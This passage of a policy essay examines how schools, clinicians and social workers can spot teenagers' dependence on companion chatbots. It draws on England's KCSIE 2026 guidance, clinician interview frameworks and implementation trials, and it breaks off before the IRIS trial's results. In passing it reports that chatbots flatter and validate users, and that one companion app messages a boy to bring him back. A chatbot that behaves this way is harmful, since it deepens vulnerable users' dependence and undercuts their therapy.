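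The complaint about generality also applies to the six words on harmful interaction, which rely heavily on "harmful" but give no number of hours, warning sign or question to ask. The department told respondents who wanted more practical help on violence between children that KCSIE is statutory guidance "rather than a practice manual", and the same presumably goes for chatbots. Peters (2026), in *KCSIE 2026*, a post for computing teachers, says that the new edition does not create a completely new duty and that schools should now consider AI within their existing arrangements. She suggests that teachers consider questions such as whether someone has faked an image, whether a pupil has given personal information to an AI service and whether AI played a part in bullying. None of these questions would help a teacher in Callum's case.

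The department's other guidance on AI comes closer to his case. HCR Law's *Keeping children safe in the age of AI*, a law firm's summary, lists deepfakes and emotional dependency on AI tools among the risks that schools' child protection and online safety policies must now cover. A school that takes this seriously has to write something about dependency, and whoever writes it has to think about what staff should do.

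The most detailed new requirements cover schools' filtering and monitoring systems. SWGfL explains that schools must now review these systems at least once every academic year, with a named senior member of staff in charge, and keep a record of the checks. A written duty can enforce such checks, but they do little for a pupil whose heavy AI use happens at home, at night, on his own phone.

### What staff must read, and whom they must tell

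Before September 2026, schools could let staff who don't work directly with children read a shortened version of part one, the part of KCSIE meant for everyone. The department has removed that version, so all staff, including caretakers and cooks, must now read part one in full. The department also produced an overview, which it describes as a quick reference that does not replace any of the guidance. Fewer than one in five responses raised concerns that amounted to opposing the change, though some pointed out that long documents are difficult for staff with limited literacy or English.

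But the new wording on chatbots is in part two, which covers the management of safeguarding and is mainly for governors and senior staff. Callum's teacher could read everything she is legally required to read and never see it. The guidance therefore does not ensure that every teacher in England learns about companion chatbots at the start of term.

In part one she would find a list of warning signs for mental health problems, which Smoothwall reproduces: significant changes in behavior, ongoing difficulty sleeping, withdrawing from social situations, not wanting to do things the child usually likes, and physical signs of self-harm or self-neglect. She has seen at least two of these in Callum. The list doesn't mention chatbots and doesn't need to, because her job is to notice that something is wrong and pass it on. A council's summary, *Key changes introduced in Keeping Children Safe in Education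 (KCSIE) 2026* (2026), adds that staff should spot problems early, make sure support is in place and refer pupils to specialists where necessary, but are not there to diagnose.

She tells the designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who takes charge of child protection. Every school must have one. The lead decides whether to handle a concern inside the school, ask local family services for help, or refer the child to social care or the police. Peters says that teachers should report a concern about AI promptly to the lead and not investigate it themselves. So in the English system the teacher doesn't have to work out whether grief or a chatbot is keeping Callum awake. That falls to the lead, whose formal role gives them a reason to have read paragraph 163.

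*Key changes to Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026), by Wrigleys, another law firm, says the new edition requires leads to have the skills and experience for the job as well as the status and authority. It also says schools need robust cover for when the lead is away, with deputies trained to the same standard. Smoothwall quotes the department's suggestion of a confidential shared mailbox. These administrative details may matter more to Callum than the six words do, because a teacher who finally decides to say something should still reach someone when the lead is off sick.

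### Sexual images made with AI

The guidance is much more definite about sexual images, and the consultation improved it. The old wording referred to sharing nude and semi-nude images. In February the department proposed to replace this with "self-generated intimate images and/or videos", including those made with AI. About 86% of the respondents who expressed a view agreed. Some of the others pointed out that "self-generated" excludes the case that worries schools most. If a classmate runs a girl's holiday photograph through a nudify app, she has not generated the image, so the proposed wording would not have covered what happened to her.

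The department accepted the point. It dropped "self-generated" and added "making", so the guidance now covers images taken by the child, taken by someone else or created with AI. It kept the everyday word "nudes" because young people understand it. If officials had simply counted the votes, they would have adopted the worse wording, so this is some evidence that consulting on a standard is worth the months it takes. A trainer can correct a slide overnight but may not have a few hundred safeguarding leads to check it for gaps.

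The word "making" also means the duty applies earlier. *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes* (2024), advice from UKCIS, a UK body that brings together government, companies and charities on internet safety, defined its subject as sending or posting images. Under the 2026 wording, staff must act when a pupil has made a fake nude of a classmate, even if the pupil has not yet sent it to anyone.

Staff are to treat every such incident as a safeguarding matter, whether or not the people involved consented. According to the council's summary, schools should respond in proportion, taking into account the children's ages and development and any coercion or exploitation. The lead should be told both about two sixteen-year-olds who willingly swapped pictures and about a boy who made fakes of six girls in his year, but should respond very differently to each case. Irwin Mitchell's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), a law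 firm's summary, adds that taking and sharing nude photographs of under-18s is a crime, including AI-generated images. The guidance also treats abuse between children as a safeguarding issue for the accused child, so the boy should get help as well as punishment.

A teacher who hears about a fake nude therefore knows that it counts as a safeguarding incident, that she must report it and to whom. She has no such guidance for chatbot dependence. Part of the reason is that dependence is a pattern rather than a single event, so nobody could expect two teachers to apply a rule like "all incidents of chatbot dependence require a safeguarding response" in the same way. Written rules suit harms that people can recognize when they see them. This seriously limits the case for guidelines and legal duties on AI, since professionals most need help with dependence and delusions.

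### Guidance without legal force

Most guidance on AI-related harms is only advice. Hwb, the Welsh education platform, developed an online guide for schools with the UK Safer Internet Centre. *Generative AI* warns that many AI tools were not designed with children in mind and advises schools to set up ways to report problems and plans for handling incidents. Pennsylvania has guidance for educators on AI companions. Clinicians can use the AWARE framework but are not required to.

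Advice can go into detail that a legal document can't. In June 2025 the National Crime Agency and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, issued a guide for people who work with children, announced in the IWF's *Professionals working with children given 'vital guidance'* (2025). The guide's IWF section on pupils who make nude images of their peers tells staff to treat the images like any other child abuse imagery and report them to the safeguarding lead immediately. Advice also tends to come first. The UKCIS document already included case studies involving AI, as Tes' *Nude and semi-nude images and AI risks* reported, before the department added AI-generated nudes to the statutory wording.

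Advice is weak because only people who look for it will read it, and nobody gets into trouble for ignoring it. England partly solves this by linking to the non-statutory documents from the statutory one. This is sensible, but the respondents who complained about links had a point, because each link leads to another document that a busy person may not open.

Social workers have less guidance. The National Association of Social Workers, the main US professional body, offers resources on AI. A survey of 1,179 US social workers in 2025 and 2026 dealt mainly with their own use of AI, not with harm to clients. That focus is understandable, because a social worker who pastes a family's details into a chatbot can already break confidentiality, and her employer is liable. But it doesn't help the social worker who visits Callum's family and assumes that he has a girlfriend. Even an excellent code on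 her own use of AI might not make her any more likely to ask whom he talks to at night.

### What reading alone changes

Sending health professionals written guidance seems to improve their practice slightly, although trainers often say it changes nothing. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials* (2020) covers 84 studies, 32 of them randomized trials, in which health professionals received guidelines, summaries, newsletters or similar material. Compared with sending nothing, sending material raised the share of professionals who followed the recommended practice by a median of 4 percentage points (interquartile range 1 to 9). The reviewers have moderate confidence in this result. For patients the median gain was 2 points, which they describe as probably little or no difference.

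Cochrane's other review found the same median, four points, for courses. The two reviews covered different trials, so they don't show that a leaflet is as good as a workshop. Still, a manager choosing between an ordinary course and an ordinary mailing can't assume that the course will change more people. An older and larger review, *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies* (Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues, 2004), put the median for educational materials at about 8 points. I would not rely on that figure, because it came from only four trials that randomized whole practices or other groups.

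The case for a written standard rests on its reach. Suppose a district has 1,000 staff, and 300 of them take a voluntary course that changes what 4 in every 100 participants do, or 12 people. A document sent to all 1,000 with the same effect would change what 40 people do. That rate already accounts for most of the people who would throw the document away unread, because the trials generally counted everyone who was sent the material.

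KCSIE is a poor match for the documents in those trials, however. Doctors typically received something short about one decision, such as which drug to prescribe. KCSIE has more than 400 numbered paragraphs on everything from recruitment checks to changing rooms, and only six words in one of them extend contact risk to chatbots. In the consultation, 29% called the document too long and 34% thought the length about right. Some said the length discourages people from reading it thoroughly. If KCSIE could work only by getting teachers to read those six words and then ask pupils about chatbots, it would probably have almost no effect.

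### Whether safeguarding duties change what schools do

There is little direct evidence on whether KCSIE changes how staff behave. No controlled study appears to exist, and one would be hard to do because each edition takes effect in every school in England on the same day.

The consultation provides weak evidence about awareness. The department had heard that schools sometimes overlook the extra safeguarding rules for children under five, so it asked respondents whether they knew about them. Of the 462 whose jobs meant they should know, 441 said they did. But people who answer a government consultation on safeguarding are the most likely to know the rules, and knowing them is only the first step in getting help to Callum.

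The evidence on sexual harassment between pupils is more worrying. The department added a section on it to KCSIE in 2018. For the 2021 *Review of sexual abuse in schools and colleges*, inspectors from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, visited 32 schools and colleges and spoke to over 900 young people. They found that harassment was so common that many pupils saw no point in reporting it, and that staff consistently underestimated it. Nearly three years of statutory guidance had not fixed the problem. The guidance may have helped a little, since nobody knows what the same schools would have been like without it. The 32 schools and colleges are also not a national sample.

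The best evidence for legal duties comes from a stricter kind of law. In 2009 Western Australia began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compared the years before and after the change. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and cases confirmed by investigators rose from 160 a year to 327. The law seems to have roughly doubled the number of abused children identified.

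It also brought in many more reports that investigators did not confirm, and the confirmed share fell from about 24% to 13%. New laws usually arrive with training and publicity, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the law's. A bigger problem is that the Australian duty personally bound members of named professions to report a crime, whereas schools in England must have regard to a document in which chatbots are one example of one kind of risk. The Australian result is reasonable support for strict duties on AI-generated sexual images, which are also illegal, but it gives much less reason to expect that a duty would uncover dependence.

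When discussing how schools pass on information about pupils at risk, the department itself wrote that "guidance alone is not sufficient" and that it would consider what more it could do.

### Roles and inspection

Defenders of legal duties can reasonably reply to the evidence on reading that KCSIE was not designed to work by being read. They argue that a duty creates a post whose holder does the reading, and obliges the school to have a policy, a record and a route for concerns. Ofsted checks safeguarding in every full inspection, and the serious consequences of failing give head teachers a stronger reason to act than a leaflet can. Individuals also have something at stake. In *Updates to Keeping Children Safe in Education*, written for regulated professionals and their regulators, Etherington (2026) describes the implications for them as significant.

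This reply fits the findings on gatekeeper training well. In Cobb County, most trained staff never asked a student about suicide. If most teachers won't ask, it makes sense to require them only to notice and pass on their concerns, and to leave the asking to one person who does it often enough to stay good at it. A typical teacher may meet one student like Callum a year, while a safeguarding lead in a large school may meet a dozen and can learn from the earlier cases.

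It also has weak points. The lead can ask Callum only if his teacher reports him, and she may not, because many seventeen-year-olds are sleepy and sad. He may not confide in a senior member of staff he has hardly met, since the Cobb County results suggest that students open up to adults they already know. If he does confide, the lead needs somewhere to send him. A legal duty on schools does not shorten a clinic's waiting list, and some respondents to the consultation objected that the new mental health section raises expectations of schools while specialist services are not available.

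Inspection leads schools, especially those under pressure, to put their effort into what an inspector can see. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that the filtering review took place, that staff signed to say they had read part one, and that the online safety policy has a paragraph on emotional dependency. The inspector can't easily tell whether anyone has asked a withdrawn boy how he spends his nights. A school could therefore pass with a well-written policy that no pupil has ever noticed.

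The log of concerns that a school's safeguarding lead already keeps would be more informative. If leads noted when AI played a part, an inspector could ask how many such entries there had been since September and what happened to the pupils. A secondary school with a thousand pupils and no entries would need to explain why. The entries would also be the first real evidence of whether the new wording had changed anything, and collecting them would take very little work.

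## The case for asking everyone about chatbot use

A safeguarding log contains only the pupils whose trouble somebody has noticed or reported. Callum is not in any log, and he could keep seeing his therapist for another year without mentioning the chatbot, because he has no particular reason to think it matters to her.

Some people think clinicians should ask every patient about chatbot use. *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026), an article in *JAMA Psychiatry*, recommends that clinicians ask whether and how patients use AI for emotional support, as they already ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol. Shaddy Saba and William Weeks think clinicians should ask because patients rarely raise the subject themselves and because the answer is useful. Saba, who teaches at New York University's school of social work, compares using AI to talking something over with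 a friend, which can be good or bad for a person.

In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question*, an NPR report on the article, Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, gives an example of how asking can help. A client who is having trouble with his spouse takes his complaints to a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation at home. A therapist who knows this can help him prepare for that conversation and explain what a chatbot won't do for a marriage.

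Tom Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the US National Institute of Mental Health, adds a safety argument in the same report. People tell chatbots things they are afraid to tell another person, which can include suicidal thoughts that a therapist needs to know about. Insel calls talking to a chatbot about mental health "the opposite of therapy", because chatbots flatter and agree with people, while a therapist is there to challenge them. But he can imagine the two working together, for instance if a patient vents to a chatbot about the day or uses it to decide what to bring to the next session. A therapist can encourage that sort of use only if she knows that the patient uses a chatbot.

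### Why patients keep quiet

The best figures on disclosure concern young people. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have used a chatbot this way (28%), but the survey found no sign that they were more likely to have told anyone. Fewer than 200 respondents had used chatbots for advice, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference in disclosure.

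Of 100 young people who have recently talked to a physician about their mental health, about 28 will have used a chatbot for advice. If they resemble other users, only four or five of the 28 will have told a trusted adult. A clinic that asks all 100 could learn about the other 23 or so. Most of them will be light users, since only about 6% of the young people who asked chatbots for advice did so daily or almost daily, which is one or two of the 28. Clinicians who ask everyone will therefore hear mostly about ordinary use, and they need to be able to respond without alarm.

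The evidence from adults is weaker but similar. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey that recruited through social media, 428 of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit answered "no" when asked about disclosing it. The researchers could not confirm that all the visits took place.

Even if most therapists hear about AI from their patients, most patients may not bring it up. In the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, more than three-quarters of over 1,200 licensed US psychologists reported that their patients discuss AI in therapy. But a psychologist with forty patients can truthfully report this if a few of them have brought it up. The same applies to the finding in Balick (2026), *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*, that 72% of European therapists have had at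 least one client talk about using AI for mental health.

Some patients don't mention their AI use because they are ashamed of it, but Sentio, an organization that trains therapists, reports from its own research that patients more often don't realize they should bring it up. Patients give similar reasons for not telling their doctors about dietary supplements. They commonly explain that the doctor never asked, that it seemed irrelevant or that they feared disapproval, according to *Use of Mood- and Stress-Relief Dietary Supplements and Over-the-Counter Medications*. A routine question deals with the first two reasons. It does less for a patient who fears disapproval, and in the survey that Balick describes, 47% of clients who use AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist.

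### The opening question

Saba suggests that a therapist begin by mentioning that AI is growing fast and that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support. She then asks, "Is that the case for you? Have you tried that?" If the patient says yes, she asks what was helpful and then whether anything was unhelpful or caused problems, before offering to go over the risks. One is that many AI companies train their models on users' conversations, including sensitive ones.

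The preamble is meant to keep clients from feeling blamed. Saba warns that clients who feel judged won't want to work with the therapist at all. This is a reason to prefer his comparison with sleep to the one Thomas Kim, a psychiatrist in Austin, makes in *Bot Talk* (Pierce, 2026), an article for Texas physicians. Kim would have doctors ask about AI as they ask about firearms, neglect or abuse. Doctors ask about guns because guns are dangerous, so a patient who is asked about chatbots alongside guns may reasonably decide to say no.

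Adults can also object that their chatbot use is legal and none of the therapist's business. Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) take this objection seriously in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*. Their intake question asks patients whether any AI tool has been important to them and whether they would like to discuss it as part of their care. The therapist explains that answering is voluntary. Discussing a product does not mean she endorses it.

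Callum might still honestly say no to any of these questions, because he thinks he's just talking to someone, not getting emotional support from AI. *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), epocrates' summary for clinicians of a journal article, describes most mental health use of chatbots as everyday emotional conversation rather than explicit help-seeking. A plainer question might work better, such as whom he talks to when he can't sleep, and whether that is ever an AI.

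It also matters when clinicians ask. Cami Winkelspecht, a psychologist in Delaware who mainly sees children and adolescents, told NPR that she was considering adding questions about AI to her intake form. A form takes no time from the session, but patients fill it in only once. Callum began his nightly conversations this spring, so if he started therapy before then, he would not have reported them on the form.

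### Five things to ask about

Suppose Callum says yes. The collaborative that Torous helped run recommends that the clinician then ask about dose and pattern, content, function, substitution and the chatbot itself. Callum's answers here are invented.

She first asks how often he talks to the chatbot, for how long, and at what time of day, which many clinicians overlooked in the vignette survey. He says he talks to it for three or four hours most nights, starting around eleven. She has been treating his bad sleep as a symptom of low mood, and now she has a second explanation for it.

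Next she asks about content, meaning what he and the chatbot talk about and whether he keeps returning to the same topics. He says they talk about games, school and his father, and lately mostly about the last argument he had with his father. Then she asks about function, meaning what he gets out of the conversations and how he feels afterwards. He says he feels calm while they are talking and flat when he stops.

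The question about substitution is whether the chatbot is replacing something that used to help. Callum says he left the bereavement group because people there kept crying, and that he can stop talking to the chatbot whenever he likes. His answer gives her something to work on, because a smaller group or a different kind might suit him, though it doesn't show that the chatbot made him leave.

Finally she asks which chatbot it is. He uses a companion app that messages him if he hasn't opened it by ten. She would not have guessed this just from knowing how many hours he spent on it. Part of the habit comes from the app's notifications, and he could turn them off tonight without giving up anything he values.

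### What AWARE would add

The AWARE framework's five headings partly overlap with Torous's. The table gives an example from each and another set of invented answers, chosen to show what the first interview could have missed.

| AWARE domain | The therapist asks | Callum's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI use | What personal or health information do you share with it? | He uploaded his father's hospital letters and asked whether the doctors had missed something |
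| Why | When do you choose to talk with AI, and when with a person? | He goes to the chatbot to talk about his father, because his mother gets upset |
| Attachment | What is it like when you can't use it? | The app was down one evening, and he was frantic |
| Reality and risk | Has it played a part in decisions about treatment? Have you discussed suicide with it? | It agreed that the group wasn't right for him. He once told it he didn't want to wake up |
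| Effect on functioning | How has it affected your sleep, school and relationships? | He sleeps five hours, but he thinks the summer would have been worse without it |

If the fourth answer is yes, the therapist leaves the AWARE framework and carries out a standard risk assessment. AWARE's questions only establish whether AI is involved, and Hudon and colleagues do not offer them as a way to assess suicide risk.

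They keep attachment separate from functioning because a patient's bond with a chatbot can matter clinically even when he is coping well. They also want clinicians to record benefits, which is why Callum's remark about the summer belongs in the notes. They consider "uses ChatGPT" a nearly useless entry. A good entry takes a few sentences to give the hours, the purpose, any change in beliefs or treatment decisions, and the effects on daily life. They caution that even if the patient denied discussing suicide with an AI, such an entry does not show that he is free of suicide risk.

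The framework's suggested questions under "AI use" are all about what information the patient shares, not how long he spends using AI. Hudon and colleagues do tell clinicians to establish frequency and duration, and their summary guide includes "How often?" But a therapist who worked from the longer list alone could repeat the mistake that Torous's team found. Asking about frequency and duration before using AWARE would avoid this.

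Time is a more serious problem. There are 28 suggested questions under the five headings. At a minute each, they would take more than half of Callum's 45-minute session and almost twice the 15 minutes that Shpiner says physicians have for a patient. Hudon and colleagues don't intend anyone to ask them all. A patient who uses ChatGPT to summarize lecture notes needs one or two questions, while one who spends hours a day seeking reassurance from a companion chatbot needs many more.

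They also acknowledge that they proposed the framework without a Delphi study (repeated rounds in which experts rate proposals until they reach consensus) or a study of how well the questions work as measures. They expect the domains to overlap because the domains are meant to guide an interview, not produce a score. A scored questionnaire would be a separate project and would need an agreed definition of the problem.

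AWARE also isn't meant for everyone. Hudon and colleagues recommend it only for patients who have disclosed AI use or whose use the clinician judges relevant. Brenner and colleagues similarly conclude that clinicians should ask when it is clinically relevant, and they don't regard asking every patient as a settled professional duty. But a clinician often can't tell whether a patient's AI use is relevant until she has asked about it. It is probably sensible to ask everyone Saba's short question and to use something like AWARE with the few whose answers call for it.

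No one knows whether asking even the short question changes anyone's care. Brenner and colleagues say that no comparative evidence shows that their framework improves outcomes. Hudon and colleagues still want to find out whether AWARE makes patient histories more complete, which would be much easier to show than better outcomes. The most similar trials are those of screening for partner violence. A therapist doesn't need a trial before she asks a sleepless boy what he does at night, but a clinic that requires clinicians to ask every patient about chatbot use needs stronger evidence, because the thirty seconds or few minutes this takes would otherwise be spent on something else.

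### How the diagnosis changes the questions

The follow-up questions should also depend on the patient's condition. Torous's collaborative discussed the conditions below, but most of the wording of the questions is illustrative.

When patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder use a chatbot for repeated reassurance, how often they ask may matter more than how many hours they spend. If a man is afraid that he left the gas on, his therapist would want to know how often he asks the chatbot about it, how long the relief lasts and what happens if he waits an hour before asking. Twenty minutes a day with thirty requests for reassurance could be a worse sign in him than an hour of use is in someone else.

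For a patient with depression, the concern is rumination, going over the same negative thoughts again and again. The useful questions are whether his conversations with the chatbot ever lead to new thoughts and how he feels an hour later. One client in Portugal, whom Balick quotes, found it comforting to unload thoughts into a chatbot but also easy to get stuck in a loop. If Callum is depressed, his therapist should worry more about his nightly return to that last argument with his father than about the games.

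When a patient has mania or psychosis, a clinician needs to ask about his ideas, because a chatbot may elaborate on a delusion. If asked directly whether AI has changed his beliefs, the patient may sincerely say no, since a person with a delusion usually thinks he has discovered something. The AWARE question about times when the AI responded to his beliefs differently from how other people did is better. The clinician could also ask what he and the chatbot have been working on together.

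A clinician who asks about chatbot use needs to ask about medication too. Darlene King, a psychiatrist who wants clinicians to ask about AI in routine history taking, told ConsultantLive about patients who say that ChatGPT has known them for two years and doesn't think they have schizophrenia. King responds by going carefully through the symptoms and earlier assessments with the patient. These patients are open about the chatbot because they regard it as a second opinion, but they may not mention it if they have stopped taking their medication as a result.

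### Reading the conversation together

Torous's group also suggests asking whether the patient would share the transcript. Patients leave things out when they describe a conversation, and Callum can't easily judge whether the replies he got were good. Joseph Schneider, a Dallas pediatrician whom Pierce interviewed, would have patients bring their AI conversations to appointments to review with their doctor. The American Psychological Association gives similar advice, according to Sentio's summary, and adds that therapists can coach patients to write prompts that challenge unhelpful thinking instead of affirming it.

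A client's chatbot transcripts may mention the therapist. Some adult clients of a therapist named Sutelman have asked a chatbot about observations he made in their sessions. He told Ocean State Media that the chatbot's replies tend to validate the client and so invalidate the work of therapy. That is unpleasant to read, but a therapist would rather know that clients are asking a chatbot about her interpretations.

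Callum's conversations run to hundreds of hours, too many for anyone to read. It would be more practical for him to choose one, perhaps from a bad night, and read ten minutes of it with her. That sample can show how the chatbot talks to him about his father, but it can't rule out harm that built up over months.

Privacy is the harder objection. Callum's chats are also about his mother, who never agreed to appear in them, and he has uploaded his father's medical letters. Anything the therapist copies into her notes becomes part of a record that others may one day be entitled to see. Brenner and colleagues advise clinicians never to demand private conversation logs and to review selected content only with permission. Reading the chats on the patient's phone, without keeping a copy, would avoid much of the problem.

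Asking for the transcript too early can also discourage a client from talking. Callum talks freely to the chatbot partly because no adult is listening. If his therapist asks for the transcript in the first five minutes, he may decide that he has already said too much. It is better to ask for it last, and to accept a refusal without making an issue of it.

### Teachers and social workers

McBain and colleagues think that educators, like parents and clinicians, should consider asking young people about chatbots, but teachers have no intake interview in which to ask. A teacher who questioned a class of thirty one by one would learn only what pupils are willing to say in front of each other. She can instead mention to everyone, in a lesson that touches on AI, that plenty of people talk to chatbots when they feel low and that she is happy to hear about it.

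With Callum she would be case-finding, because she has already seen him change. She could catch him alone, mention that he has been falling asleep in first period, and ask what his evenings are like. If he says he stays up talking, she can ask whether that's with friends or an app. She doesn't need the other 27 questions. She shouldn't promise to keep his answer secret, because in England she would have to pass a concern on to the safeguarding lead, and it is fairer to tell him that before he answers.

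The social worker has a better opening to ask about chatbots than the clinician or the teacher. She already asks about money, routines and who is in the house, and some companion apps charge a subscription, so chatbot use could come up when she discusses the family's bills. When Callum's mother mentioned that he talks to someone at two in the morning, "Do you know who?" would have been enough to begin with. If the social worker then tells Callum what his mother said, he may feel that the two of them have been discussing him, so she might do better to ask him about his nights as if for the first time.

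*How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a short guide for primary care and psychiatry, reduces the clinician's task to finding out what the patient wants from the tool, whether he is using it safely, and whether it supplements or replaces professional care. A social worker could find out the first and last of these during an ordinary home visit. Judging safety is a job for the therapist, who has heard about the bad sleep but doesn't know about the chatbot use at two in the morning. If the family agrees, the social worker could call her.

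## The case for changing the workplace: feedback, prompts and referral routes

The social worker may never make that call, even if she knows all about companion chatbots. She has other families to see that afternoon, she doesn't know the therapist's name, and her visit form has no space for it. People who would start with the workplace think most professional behavior is like this. In their view, staff mostly do what their setting makes easy, so a course that leaves the setting alone won't change much for long. They would spend the money on showing staff what they actually do, prompting them at the moment they could act, and giving them a knowledgeable colleague to ask. They would also set up a referral pathway, an agreed route with a named person at the end.

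These ideas come from implementation science, the study of how to get recommended practices into routine professional work. Researchers have tested all of them in health care, some in hundreds of trials.

### How feedback works

Audit and feedback means measuring what professionals do and showing them the result against a standard or against their peers. EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), an account from the local health network, describes a pilot of this approach in 21 Melbourne general practices (family doctors' clinics) in late 2025. Each doctor received a report drawn from data the practice already collected. One of the report's two topics was screening for chronic kidney disease in patients at higher risk.

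Suppose a doctor has 80 such patients (the numbers here are invented). For the audit, the organizers pick a practice that guidelines recommend and that shows up in the records, here a kidney test. They count how many of the 80 have had it and find 32, or 40%. The feedback is a page that compares her 40% with a benchmark, perhaps the 70% that the best doctors in the area reach, and lists the 48 patients who have not had the test. She decides what to do, such as asking the nurse to book them in, and some months later the organizers count again.

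All the doctors who took part in the Melbourne evaluation wanted more reports, and 83% thought the reports would probably improve care, but only 37% gave reading one a high or moderate priority, and some doubted the data. Practice managers and nurses often did the follow-up work, which is a reason to send the report to them too. EMPHN has not yet measured whether patients' care changed.

### What 292 trials found

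Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomized trials, with evidence up to June 2020. In the 177 that compared feedback with no feedback and measured whether professionals followed a recommended practice, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6). When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), an estimate in which they have moderate confidence.

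Courses did about as well as feedback, with a median of 4 points, so the reviews don't justify moving money from training to feedback. The trials also don't separate the two cleanly, since 56% of the study arms in the feedback review included education for clinicians.

How organizers gave the feedback seems to matter. Effects were larger when the data were about individuals rather than teams, when the report compared people with top performers or a benchmark, and when a respected local colleague they already knew was involved. Interactive feedback did better than a written report alone, and an action plan helped. Comparing people with the average of their peers made no clear difference, perhaps because half of them learn they are already above average.

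The reviewers also expected repeated feedback to work better, but it was associated with smaller effects. This may be because organizers repeat feedback when the behavior is hard to change, or because staff stop opening the reports after the first few. These patterns are weak evidence, like those for courses, and Cochrane wants further trials to confirm them.

Two findings support using feedback to get clinicians to ask about chatbots. Feedback led to larger gains where performance was poor to begin with, and few clinicians now ask in any detail. Gains were also larger when organizers combined feedback with other measures.

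But the trials studied a different kind of work. In 81% of them the recipients were physicians, and the most common targets were prescribing (47%) and ordering tests (35%). The review covers only health professionals, not teachers. Unlike a prescription, which is recorded automatically, a conversation about how a patient spends his nights enters the record only if somebody writes it down.

### Fitting the remedy to the obstacle

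Perhaps feedback does so little on average because organizers use it without asking what stops staff from recognizing or responding to harm. Callum's therapist may be short of time. His teacher may not think that sleepiness is worth reporting. The social worker may never have considered that "someone" could be a chatbot, and she is the only one of the three whom a talk about chatbots would obviously help.

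Implementation researchers therefore often recommend tailoring, which means finding out what stops people and choosing a remedy to match. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, a Cochrane review updated in February 2026, covers 79 trials. The odds that professionals followed a recommendation were 1.49 times as high with tailored strategies as with untailored ones, and 1.34 times as high as with no strategy. If 20 professionals in 100 would otherwise follow a recommendation, tailoring would raise that to about 27 in the first comparison and 25 in the second.

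Tailoring appears to improve practice more when compared with a generic strategy than when compared with nothing, which makes little sense. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so the difference between them is probably not real. The reviewers conclude that tailoring probably improves practice slightly. The 52 studies added since the previous version did not change this conclusion.

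### Prompts on the screen

A prompt is cheaper than a tailored program, because someone writes it once and the software shows it every time. Prompts usually appear in the electronic record while the clinician is with the patient. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials of such systems. In an accompanying *BMJ* editorial, Sarkar describes the improvements in care as modest and says they varied widely between trials. In the 30 trials that measured clinical outcomes, patients did not do significantly better.

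A large trial in Catalonia gives a better idea of what a prompt might do for a conversation. Coma, Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*, randomized 269 primary care centers where doctors and nurses already received monthly feedback. At about half, a window also popped up when staff opened the record of a patient missing one of ten kinds of recommended care. After six months, staff with the pop-ups had dealt with 27.5% of these gaps, compared with 22.8% for the others.

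The gain was 7.5 percentage points for eye screening in people with diabetes (27.5% against 20.0%), but only 1.2 points for encouraging smokers to quit (12.7% against 11.4%). Of the ten tasks, talking to a smoker is the most like asking Callum about his nights, because the clinician has to start an awkward conversation and can't finish it with one click.

Clinicians also ignore many prompts. They followed computer advice about 34% of the time in a meta-analysis by Kouri and colleagues, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, though only one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. Doctors who see too many pop-ups tend to close them unread, a problem known as "alert fatigue" and covered in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of general practitioners' experiences. A prompt about chatbots would compete with the others for doctors' attention and might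 make them more likely to dismiss one about a dangerous drug combination.

### The IRIS trial

So far the evidence for changing the workplace is no stronger than the evidence for courses. The best argument for it is a trial of IRIS (Identification and Referral to Improve Safety), a program that changed several things at once to help English general practices respond to domestic violence. Like chatbot dependence, domestic violence is usually a pattern that patients don't mention, and it may show up as poor sleep or low mood. The comparison is imperfect because a woman whose partner hits her generally knows that something is wrong, while Callum thinks the chatbot helps.

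Gene Feder and his colleagues reported the results in *Identification and Referral to Improve Safety (IRIS) of women experiencing domestic violence* (2011). Of 84 eligible practices in Bristol and the London borough of Hackney, 51 joined the trial and three of them dropped out before it began, leaving 24 practices with the program and 24 without it. A computer assigned the practices, balancing the two groups for size, patients' incomes, the share of female doctors and whether the practice trained new doctors.

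The protocol by Gregory, Ramsay and colleagues (2010), in *Primary care Identification and Referral to Improve Safety of women*, lists what the 24 practices received:

- Doctors, nurses and other clinical staff had two lunchtime training sessions of two hours each, with case studies and role play. Reception staff had one hour on confidentiality and safety.
- A template popped up in the medical record when a clinician entered a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety, irritable bowel syndrome or pelvic pain. It reminded the clinician to ask about abuse and included four questions that researchers had already validated.
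- Each practice had a named advocate from a local domestic violence agency. She helped to teach the sessions, took referrals, and answered clinicians' questions by phone.
- One clinician per practice, the "champion", was offered two more days of training.
- Staff periodically saw anonymized figures for their practice's disclosures and referrals, and the practice put up posters in waiting rooms and women's toilets.

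The other 24 practices carried on as usual and could have the training afterwards. The table gives the results for the year after the second session. The ratios allow for differences between the practices.

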